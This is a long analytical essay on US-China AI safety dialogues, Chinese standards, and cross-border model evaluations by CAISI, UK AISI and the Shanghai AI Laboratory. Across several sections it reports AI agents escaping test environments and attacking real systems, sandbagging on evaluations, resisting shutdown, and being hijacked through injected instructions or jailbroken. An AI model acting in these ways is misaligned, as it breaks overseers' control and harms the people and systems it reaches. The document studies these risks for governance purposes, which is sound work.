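In February 2024, shortly before the Beijing meeting in March, TC260 issued a safety standard for generative AI services that already covered similar concerns. It mentioned the use of AI to write malware and to make chemical or biological weapons, and advised caution with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. Similar wording in later official documents would therefore not by itself show that the red lines had shaped Chinese policy.

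| Red line of March 2024 | Nearest wording in a TC260 document | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Copying or improving itself | Self-replication and self-modification | February 2024 |
| | Recursive self-improvement | September 2026 |
| Seeking power | Obtaining resources and seeking power | September 2024 |
| Helping with weapons | Making chemical or biological weapons (removed from a later draft) | February 2024 |
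| Cyberattacks | Writing malware | February 2024 |
| Deceiving designers or regulators | Deceiving people | February 2024 |
| | Deliberately doing badly on evaluations | September 2026 |
| No equivalent | Breaking out of containment | September 2026 |

Judging by the timing, only the power-seeking item could have been borrowed from the Beijing list. The Ditchley meeting could have influenced the February standard, since Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and other Chinese scientists attended. But its published statement did not mention self-replication, and Chinese officials were already worried about control. In July 2023, three months before Ditchley, the first dialogue, China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button.

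The newest wording seems to come from incidents. No red line forbids a model from escaping a test environment, though a model that escaped might go on to cross several. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that on 1 September a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration called for particular vigilance about models that bypass test environments and attack real systems. The new framework came out two weeks later. TC260 must have drafted most of it before then, but the subject was in the news, and the framework's own examples are industry reports.

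Published research is another source. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and respected think tank, argued in an essay that loss of control over AI could cause security problems in several fields. The essay cited the International AI Safety Report and Anthropic's Mythos model, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) surveys the science and has an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China. The report's chair, Bengio, also helped to start the dialogues and led the Singapore report. Ideas from the dialogues could therefore have reached Beijing through the international report, but Bengio could equally have spread them if the dialogues had never met.

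Xi Jinping spoke in Shanghai in July 2026 of measures to "forestall loss of control". A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* identified this as his first known mention of that risk in connection with AI, but doubted whether he meant what safety researchers mean by it. An essay in the party's main theory journal the day before had used a broader idea of control, which included preserving human judgment and power. Xi's use of the phrase is therefore weak evidence that he shares the researchers' concern, and weaker evidence of where any such concern came from.

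### American and company policies

American policy shows no clearer trace of the dialogues. President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, the day before the Ditchley statement appeared and more than four months before the red lines. The order covered weapons of mass destruction and autonomous cyberattacks, and required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. President Trump later rescinded it.

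Company safety policies also influenced the dialogues. In September 2023, before the first dialogue, Anthropic published a safety policy tied to dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind became the third frontier developer to adopt such a policy in May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. In Venice, the scientists presented their early-warning thresholds as a way to build on these policies and harmonise them.

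In September 2025, DeepMind extended its framework to cover models that might resist shutdown (SiliconANGLE, *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework*, 2025). The change came two months after the Shanghai statement on deception, but researchers had been publishing experiments on the problem for some time, and the Shanghai signatories themselves relied on such evidence.

Another policy resembles the red lines but has a different immediate source. The *safety security framework* (2025), in a collection kept by the research institute METR, defines loss of control with a list that includes self-replication, self-improvement, deception and power-seeking. The wording of this definition matches the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published the month before.

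### What is binding

The dialogues' statements are not binding. The scientists signed as individuals, and even the chief executive of Zhipu did not commit his company to stop anything. China's framework is not binding either, since the foreign ministry described its contents as recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

But the framework can lead to binding rules. OhmyNews describes how its categories pass into national standards, then into rules for each industry, and finally into company practice. China has begun drafting a mandatory standard for the safety of AI agents. The Standard reports a policy from May 2026 that identifies "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to better detect and block improper behaviour by agents. These measures apply to agents in general and do not prohibit the five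 behaviours on the Beijing list.

Developers mostly decide how far their own frameworks bind them. The review of the latest version of DeepMind's framework found that it still relied on the company's own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders. In China, 17 companies have made voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance, according to China Daily.

### Comparing 44 documents

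A broader comparison shows what China and the United States had in common independently of the dialogues. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) draws on 44 documents collected in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They included laws, standards, draft laws by scholars, company white papers and technical reports that developers publish with new models. Researchers who read both languages went through them line by line and labelled 430 passages by the risk or governance method they discussed. Two authors then independently graded the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

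They found strong overlap on only two risks: unreliable systems and users' lack of information about how a system works. Both countries' documents also favoured consulting many interested parties and using AI to improve safety. Overlap was moderate on model evaluations, outside audits, bias, cybersecurity and dangerous capabilities, and weak on privacy, legal liability and requirements to disclose information.

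The red lines fall mostly under dangerous capabilities, where a moderate grade could obscure a large difference. The American executive order addressed how much AI would add to someone's ability to build a chemical weapon. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, also tested models on hazardous chemicals, but it treated them as a kind of illegal content, like gambling and pornography. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing to discuss a chemical and still have the knowledge that worried the Americans. The researchers found some Chinese concern about self-replication and evasion of human control, but far more discussion of both in the American documents.

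The study has several weaknesses. The researchers relied on judgment and did not calculate how often their coders agreed. Much of the American evidence came from the Biden order, which no longer applies. Saad Siddiqui, the first author, had an interest in finding common ground because he works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues, and signed the Venice and Shanghai statements. To their credit, the researchers gave strong grades to only four subjects, none of them a red line.

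The researchers also left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country told its own people. The study therefore can't show directly whether the red lines influenced anyone. But it is a useful baseline because the documents were gathered within weeks of the Beijing meeting, so few of their writers could have had time to borrow from it.

### Did the statements change anything?

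The best argument for the dialogues is that their Chinese participants were well placed to pass on anything they learned. Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, who signed the Beijing statement, now help to lead China's AI safety institute, founded in February 2025. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, also signed. Two staff members of the government-linked China Academy of Information and Communications Technology joined them in Shanghai.

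Such access shows how an idea could have reached officials, but not that it did. Zeng had warned the Security Council in July 2023, before the first dialogue, that AI might cause human extinction, so he did not need foreign colleagues to persuade him. The ITU's claim that the Ditchley and Beijing statements informed official negotiations has the same weakness. In May 2024, two months after its chief executive signed the red lines, Zhipu joined other companies in making safety pledges at a summit in Seoul. The dialogue may have made that easier, but Zhipu also had commercial reasons to appear beside the foreign companies making the same pledges.

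The signatures are also weak evidence of Chinese intentions. The statements show that Beijing, which controls who attends, lets eminent scientists warn of existential risk alongside foreigners. A sincerely worried government would allow that, but so would one that hoped to slow its competitors, since the most capable models in 2024 were American and limits on such models would have affected American companies first.

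Critics can fairly object that the lines are too vague to enforce. The Beijing signatories did not say when an increase in power becomes "undue" or how often a model must mislead its designers to do so "consistently". The American glossary from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue does give numbers for a catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face was a real cyberattack by AI agents, but whether it crossed the fourth line depends on what counts as serious financial loss or "equivalent harm", and nobody has the authority to decide. In 2024 the signatories recognised part of the problem and called for methods to turn the lines into tests before any model was likely to cross one.

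The clearest sign of influence is at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Two of its researchers, Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao, signed the Venice statement, which proposed early-warning thresholds. Ten months later the laboratory published a risk assessment of frontier models that used "red lines" for intolerable results and "yellow lines" for early warnings. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which Lu co-wrote, updated that assessment. The idea could have come from company policies, which also use thresholds, but the vocabulary, people and dates are all consistent with the dialogues being the source. The laboratory is state-backed but is not a regulator, and its choice of method is not a government decision. On the evidence so far, the statements are cosmetic engagement as far as governments are concerned, though they may have helped some scientists decide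 what to measure.

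## Testing each other's AI models

The British physicists could measure the T-3 only because their Soviet hosts let them in. Anyone can download an open-weight AI model and test it at home without an invitation. Closed models run only on services that their developers control, so a foreign tester must ask for any access beyond what ordinary customers get. The Chinese request for access to Anthropic's Mythos model is an example.

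Rivals can test AI models in three ways. One side can test the other's models without its consent, both sides can run similar tests separately and compare the results, or they can agree to run a test together. Between the United States and China, testing without consent has become routine, and separate testing has allowed a few rough comparisons. No agreed joint test is publicly known. Testing without consent is not shared evaluation, in which researchers from both states run, check or compare the same measurements of a system.

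### Testing without asking

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests AI models for the US government. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks.

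The security results were worse for DeepSeek. An attacker can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in material it reads, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on the American models, and in the simulation some sent phishing emails and gave away passwords. CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's refusals. When the jailbreak was used, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

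In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested a stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. To get a single figure, CAISI treats the models like pupils who sit the same exam. Model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the model solves the task with probability

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It reports each model's ability on a scale where every 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task are $10^{460/400}$, or about 14, times V4's. CAISI based its estimate of the lag on GPT-5, which performed about as well as V4 and had come out eight months earlier.

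By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 matched American models that were only two months old. Neither side necessarily lied. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on one science benchmark, and V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 in high school mathematics. V4 was further behind on benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported. On one of these, PortBench, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private so that developers can't train their models on it.

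In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers only hacking. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest would suit a data analyst, and the hardest call for ten years' experience in cybersecurity. Each model also got ten runs at a simulated attack on a company network, a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

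The best open model was GLM-5.2 from Z.ai, the Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI. On the short tasks it matched the best closed models released four months before it, and on the simulated network attack it matched one released nearly seven months before. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months. The institute regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its set-up for them.

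Later that month the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Moonshot AI had launched it on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by the 27th. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on the 23rd. On average K3 reached step 17 of the network attack, against 28.5 for the strongest American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. The testers also gave it 41 real flaws in software that the Chrome browser uses. K3 never took full control of a target, while the strongest American models did so with an average of 20 flaws. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted, and their assessment mentions no agreement with Moonshot.

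Tests like these give a government good information about a rival's capabilities. When the weights are public, CAISI runs the model on its own servers, so the developer can't show inspectors a better-behaved version. But the test covers only what the developer chose to release, and the company may have a stronger model in-house. A government also learns almost nothing about a rival's intentions from the results. Chinese companies presumably publish their weights to win users, so their openness is weak evidence of what Beijing wants.

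A government can still act on the results. UK AISI treats the lag as months in which defenders can use the best closed models to strengthen their systems, before anyone can download a model with comparable attack capabilities. If the lag has shrunk, defenders should work faster, whatever the Chinese government intends.

### Safety findings or competition?

A Chinese official would have had good reason to see the DeepSeek evaluation as a competitive move. In NIST's announcement, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation compared prices and download figures, and counted how often the models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives. Those are legitimate subjects for a commerce department, but they have little to do with whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The hijacking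 result, however, matters to anyone who uses the model, including people in China.

The choice of models also favoured the American side, because all four American models came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an American safety organisation, finds those two companies' models the hardest to jailbreak, followed by Google's and xAI's and then the Chinese ones. Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* argues that most of the reported difference between the countries disappears without OpenAI and Anthropic.

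CAISI's later reports are drier and more balanced, and their criticisms are easier to believe because they also credit a rival's strengths. CAISI found that V4 was cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks CAISI tried succeeded against the model. It also found that GLM-5.2 never refused to help develop working attacks on software and answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

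However, politics may affect which reports appear. In August 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick citing press reports that CAISI had been blocked from publishing assessments and had stopped publishing results on Chinese censorship (Khanna, 2026). As recently as December, CAISI had reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. CAISI had also lost two directors since April, one after four days. Khanna's complaint was partly competitive, since he wanted more testing for Chinese propaganda.

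CAISI says it chose its benchmarks for V4 before it saw the results, which guards against picking ones that make the model look bad. A superior could still decide which finished reports to release, and outsiders can't know what the unpublished ones found.

American companies have used their own tests to compete. Anthropic (2025) told Congress that its tests of DeepSeek's R1 showed the American lead had temporarily shrunk from 18 months to 6. Anthropic sells models that compete with DeepSeek's, so it had a commercial interest in how Congress saw the race. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects K3's hacking results with a White House accusation that Moonshot had "distilled" Anthropic's technology, meaning it had trained its model on a stronger model's answers. A distilled model might well lag in hacking, but so might one whose developers had fewer chips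 or cared less about hacking.

The measurements look sound, and several are real safety findings. But competition has largely driven the choice of what to measure and announce, most obviously in 2025. UK AISI has mostly avoided this by comparing open models with closed ones instead of Chinese models with American ones, although the open models it tested were Chinese and the closed ones American.

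### Similar tests in Shanghai

Chinese researchers test American models too. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published an assessment of 18 models, eight Chinese, nine American and one French. Its researchers tested for seven extreme risks, including hacking, help with biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. They ran part of the work on Inspect, free testing software from UK AISI that CAISI also uses.

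No model crossed any of the laboratory's red lines. None crossed the yellow lines, which serve as early warnings, for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most models crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and some reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, crossed the one for self-replication or deception. The laboratory could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

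Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI that the findings "rhyme with those that come out of Western labs". The issue's title included the phrase "China cares about the same safety risks as us". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quotes that line as an example of a growing Western belief that deserves caution.

The caution is justified, because one state-backed laboratory's choice of subject shows that some well-placed Chinese researchers take these risks seriously and that the authorities let them publish, but not what China as a whole cares about. The similar results are also less surprising than they look, because the laboratory tested many of the same models as Western researchers, partly with British software, and had read the American companies' safety policies. Even so, the laboratory could have singled out the American models for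 blame if it had wanted to make propaganda, but in its summary it singled out reasoning models instead.

A second comparison, more awkward for the Chinese side, comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation whose website rates 47 frontier models on capability and safety. Cognitive Revolution reports that its ranking agrees with Gleave's, although two rankings of three groups of models would agree by chance one time in six. Concordia is telling Chinese readers, in their own language and apparently without getting into trouble, that their country's models are less safe. It is unlikely to be doing so just to please officials.

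Both comparisons match general conclusions and leave out the scores. Chinese officials may want something more exact. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also chairs a new working group on AI safety at TC260, the Chinese standards committee. At its first meeting, on 31 March 2026, he called for ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. One of his deputies is from a research institute under the Ministry of Public Security, so an idea the group adopts could easily reach the ministry. But a government has to know why a foreign score might differ from its own before it can accept that score.

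### An illustration: 30 per cent and 42 per cent

The numbers in this example are invented. An American and a Chinese team download the same model and give it the same 200 tasks. The American team records 60 successes, or 30 per cent, and the Chinese team 84, or 42 per cent. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{200} + \frac{0.42 \times 0.58}{200}} \approx 0.048$$

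The difference of 0.12 is about 2.5 standard errors. Luck alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about once in 80 comparisons.

Because both teams used the same tasks, they can compare their results more precisely by looking only at the tasks where the results differ. Suppose the model succeeded only for the Chinese team on 44 tasks and only for the American team on 20. If the two set-ups were equally good, those 64 tasks should split roughly evenly, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard error of $\sqrt{64} = 8$. The difference here is 24, or three standard errors, so luck is an even poorer explanation than it first seemed.

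Both teams also tested the same model, so the remaining explanation is how they tested it. American evaluations show that the method can change the results. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower on mathematics when CAISI ran it without a prompt that Z.ai supplies. The language of the prompt also affected results when CAISI measured censorship in Kimi K2 Thinking.

Scores may also differ because of the tools used in testing. An AI agent works through software that lets it run commands and read files, and the tester limits how much text the agent may process. CAISI's scores on a well-known set of programming problems tend to be lower than other testers', which CAISI attributes to differences in prompts, software and limits.

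The teams may also have scored the answers differently. On the benchmark of browser flaws, K3 gets 32 per cent with credit for partial progress, but zero if only full control of the target counts. CAISI's own figure for GLM-5.2 on that benchmark changed from 21.4 per cent in its solo July report to 24 per cent in the report it published with UK AISI later that month.

The two teams can look for the cause by exchanging set-ups. If the Americans rerun the tasks with the Chinese prompts and now get 41 per cent, the prompts probably explain the gap.

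This only works if neither team changes its result after seeing the other's. The American team might worry that 30 per cent makes it look incompetent and recheck its work for mistakes. It would probably find some, since most experiments contain a few. Even if nobody cheats, teams that look for mistakes only when their results disagree will end up with similar results, and the agreement will mean very little.

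Each team can guard against this by committing to its result before the exchange. It writes its scores, prompts and scoring rules into a file $m$, adds a long random string $r$, and sends the other team

$$c = H(r, m)$$

where $H$ is a cryptographic hash function. Such a function turns any file into a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same one. Once both teams have sent their fingerprints, they exchange the files and the random strings. Each then recomputes the other's fingerprint, and if anyone has altered a file, the fingerprints won't match. The random string keeps the result secret in the meantime. There are only 201 possible success counts, from 0 to 200, so a team that already knew the rest of the file could otherwise try each count until the fingerprint matched.

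A commitment can't stop a team from running the test ten times and submitting the result it likes best, so the teams should also fix the tasks, the prompts and the number of runs in advance. A commitment also can't expose a team that invents its figures from the start, though exchanging set-ups might. CAISI's early choice of benchmarks for V4 was a milder form of fixing the test in advance, but no Chinese team held a fingerprint to check it against.

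### Joint tests, so far without China

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), separates cooperation into coordination, where parties pursue a common goal in parallel, and collaboration, where they do the work together. Their example of collaboration is the American and British institutes' joint test of OpenAI's o1 model in 2024.

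Those two institutes also belong to an international network of government AI institutes, which began with a pilot test in November 2024. The testers used Inspect and Moonshot, a Singaporean program unrelated to the Chinese company of that name, to test an American model, Meta's Llama 3.1. The network had no Chinese founding members. It has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science and has published a list of key practices for testing, according to NIST.

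China has suitable partners. The founding members of its AI safety institute include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua University and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, according to AI Safety in China. All three have staff who work on AI safety or evaluation.

The closest precedent for testing between rival states comes from within the United States. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results. The two companies compete fiercely, and both risked embarrassment. But they work under the same laws, and neither had to consider whether its results would help a foreign military. They came close to a further agreement in 2026 but did not reach one, which suggests that terms are hard to settle even between companies in the same city.

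A government could learn more from a joint test by American and Chinese researchers than from downloading a model. Granting access would be a credible signal, because a developer that had lied about its safeguards would be the most reluctant to grant it. Both governments would also have a measurement that their own people had helped to produce, as they did after the Soviet and American nuclear tests of 1988.

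### What rivals can share safely

Bucknall and colleagues consider four dangers of working with a rival on AI safety. The work might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a hidden weakness in shared software. They judge that it is easier to cooperate on writing common protocols and on research into verification, meaning ways to check claims about AI systems, than on shared infrastructure and evaluations.

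Evaluations are harder partly because a good tester tries to draw out the most a model can do, and the developer may be able to use the same method. Researchers once found that models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step", and Bucknall and colleagues point out that developers now build this instruction into some reasoning models. A precise test for a dangerous skill also gives anyone who wants to build that skill a way to measure progress. Running the test can also be risky. According to Khanna's letter, K3 escaped from an outside tester's environment in August 2026 and reached the open internet. Two governments would find such an accident much harder to explain if it happened during a joint test.

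The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, has published a short guide for organisers of unofficial dialogues. *Topics for Track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) proposes subjects intended to avoid spreading dangerous know-how or revealing how capable a country's systems are. Two of them concern evaluations: how to govern rigorous testing, and the technical detail of tests for abilities that might help an AI system evade human oversight. The Shanghai laboratory already tests for some of these abilities, such as deliberately doing badly on an evaluation, so the two sides have something specific to compare.

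The table combines advice from both groups.

| Subject | Easier to share | Riskier to share |
|---|---|---|
| Test software | General programs such as Inspect | Privileged access to a partner's test systems |
| Test methods | Checks for bias, false content and unreliable benchmarks | Ways to draw out the most from a model on dangerous tasks |
| Models | Findings that are already public | Experiments on unreleased models |
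| Safety practice | Lessons from risk assessment, and definitions of an AI incident | Details of how a company protects its model weights |

Governments have shared safety technology with a rival before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for electronic warhead locks. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing secrets about the weapons. The Energy Department later refused China's request for help with such locks, so low technical risk doesn't guarantee that a government will agree to share.

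One objection to sharing test results, even on subjects on the safe side of the table, is that they reveal the weaknesses of whoever shares them. Guest and Williams give the example of a country that shows its rivals where to attack by admitting that the AI systems in its critical infrastructure are not robust. A rival that learns a country is weaker than it had thought may also act more boldly. Even if a developer shares no results and only mentions that it has started testing for a certain danger, listeners may infer that its models have become good enough to pose that danger.

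The objection is weak for open-weight models, since any attacker can download GLM-5.2 and find its faults without CAISI's help. Publicity may even prompt a developer to do better. In November 2026, four months after CAISI's assessment, staff of Concordia AI and Z.ai published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The timing alone doesn't show that the American tests contributed to it.

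The objection is strong for closed and unreleased models, and it applies more to the American side, because the most capable American models are closed while several leading Chinese developers publish their weights. Washington can therefore learn a good deal about Chinese models without giving anything up, and a joint test would expose more on its side than on China's. But downloading weights doesn't let Washington examine a Chinese model before release or see what the developer does after a bad result. Whether that access is worth the exposure depends on how much Washington worries about accidents in Chinese laboratories.

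The safest subjects are also poor signals. A dishonest government could spend a week comparing definitions of an AI incident with a rival's delegation as easily as an honest one could. A useful test has to carry some risk of embarrassment, preferably mainly for a host who has lied.

Limiting detail is one way to reduce the remaining exposure. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which Bucknall and colleagues cite as a precedent, countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. An AI test could work similarly if the testers reported only whether a model had crossed an agreed line, like the yellow and red ones in Shanghai, and kept the scores and successful attacks to themselves. This would give an attacker little useful information, but it would also hide how close a model had come to the line.

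## AI company contacts with Chinese experts, and the official talks of 2026

In July and October 2023, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere met Chinese experts from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions in Geneva to discuss the dangers of AI. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation best known for its work in the Middle East, arranged the meetings, and the American, British and Chinese governments knew about them. Neither side announced the meetings. The Financial Times revealed them in January 2024, relying largely on people who had attended.

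The participants discussed technical cooperation and the need for more safety research. According to the newspaper, some of their policy proposals contributed to the UN Security Council's debate on AI that July and the British summit in November, and they planned further talks. Nobody has publicly matched a proposal from Geneva to either government's policy, so on the public record the meetings were cosmetic engagement. This judgment is less certain than usual, because a government that used something from a confidential meeting would have little reason to say so.

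The big Chinese companies, such as ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, sent nobody to Geneva. No American frontier developers signed the Beijing red lines five months after the second meeting. The people who trained the two countries' most capable models therefore did not meet on either occasion.

### The request in Singapore

A much shorter conversation in 2026 had a more visible effect on the White House. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company decided against a general release. Only the US government and about 40 organisations got access, according to Exame's *China teria solicitado uso de modelo mais avançado da Anthropic* (2026). That month the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, hosted a closed Track 2 meeting in Singapore, where a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic's staff for access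 to Mythos. Anthropic refused.

The New York Times first reported the story on 11 May, three days before Trump and Xi met in Beijing. According to the newspaper, the request alarmed officials at the National Security Council, which advises the president.

Outlets that retold the story differ on who was behind the request. In TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, American officials say that Beijing had almost certainly approved it. Exame writes that the request did not come from the Chinese government, although the access was meant for the government. Taiwan's 自由時報, in *美中AI競爭升溫 紐時：中國智庫爭取Anthropic開放模型遭拒* (2026), says only that some officials think Beijing is trying every way to get the best American technology.

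These three versions can all be true, since a think-tank employee is not the government but may well have its approval. None of them names the person or the institute, or cites a document showing approval. The American officials may have had secret intelligence. They may also have reasoned that Chinese delegates need permission to attend such meetings, but that permission doesn't cover everything a delegate says outside the sessions.

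### What each side could infer

Washington most needed to know why China wanted the model. A government would ask for Mythos whether it hoped to repair the software in its own banks or to break into American ones. Asking carried little risk, since the worst likely outcome was an embarrassing refusal. Washington could therefore infer very little about Chinese intentions from the request, even if Xi had approved it personally.

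It said more about Chinese capabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst put the chance that China already had a comparable model, its own or a stolen copy, at 0.3. A country with such a model might still ask for Mythos with probability 0.1, perhaps as cover, and a country without one might ask with probability 0.4. After the request, the analyst should lower the estimate to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.1}{0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.03}{0.31} \approx 0.10$$

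So the request was, if anything, mildly reassuring about China's progress. According to Exame, it instead made some of Trump's staff more convinced that Beijing would do anything to close the gap. They may be right, but a polite request to the manufacturer is weak evidence for that.

The Chinese representative could have sent a more informative signal by asking Anthropic to run Mythos on Chinese-made software and report the flaws. This would have helped China mostly with defence, but it would also have given an American company a list of holes in Chinese systems. Chinese security officials would have hated that, so making the request anyway would have been a credible signal of defensive intent.

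Beijing learned little from the refusal itself, because any Chinese customer would have got the same answer. Anthropic already barred people in China from using its products, and in September 2025 it had extended the ban to companies abroad that China might control, as 自由時報 notes. Washington's reaction revealed more, because it suggested that the White House saw the model as a strategic asset.

By August, Chinese officials were worried that the United States could use Mythos as a weapon and were asking why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*. The complaint closely resembles the request in Singapore, which makes it more likely that the request reflected official thinking. But newspapers had reported the refusal three months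 earlier, so officials could have picked up the complaint from them.

In June the US government took partial control over access to Anthropic's newest model after Amazon found a way around the model's safeguards. According to a source in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw it. Two weeks later the Commerce Department allowed the company to release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", as CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026) reported. After that, a Chinese expert would have needed approval from both the department and the company to get access.

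### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. He and Xi discussed an official dialogue on AI but did not formalise it, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Beijing still treated the matter as settled in principle. Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026) reported that in July China's foreign ministry spoke of putting into practice the two leaders' "important consensus" on AI.

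Over the summer, Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese developers that had stolen American intellectual property, and China's commerce ministry promised "all necessary measures" in response. On 8 September, three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. China called the accusation groundless.

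Preparations for talks continued anyway. In early September, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks*, a Reuters report in The Korea Times, described an American idea for preventing cyberattacks by AI, in which the two governments would ask their AI laboratories to "police themselves" and share information. The only source for this was anonymous, and the Treasury denied that it had planned a meeting.

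Self-policing suited an administration that disliked regulation. At a G20 meeting that same week, China joined the United States in signing principles that discourage rules specific to AI. But a laboratory that reports its own accident gives its competitors an advantage, so each would prefer that the others report first. Neither government could tell whether a laboratory that reported nothing was safe or was withholding information. The published results of the September summit do not mention the idea.

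Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier in charge of trade, in New York on 20 September and announced the dialogue's existence. Bessent also said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Each government published its own text after Xi's state visit to Washington later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

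| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" it | They agreed on its establishment |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but China kept its own wording. The difference is harmless as long as everyone knows that the two terms mean the same thing, but an official could later argue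 that an accident with an ordinary chatbot was not an "SI incident".

More seriously, the quoted passages don't define "incident" in either vocabulary. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the term covered a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash. An American official might want to report a stolen model through the channel, and a Chinese official might take the report as an accusation.

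### One session and an unstaffed line

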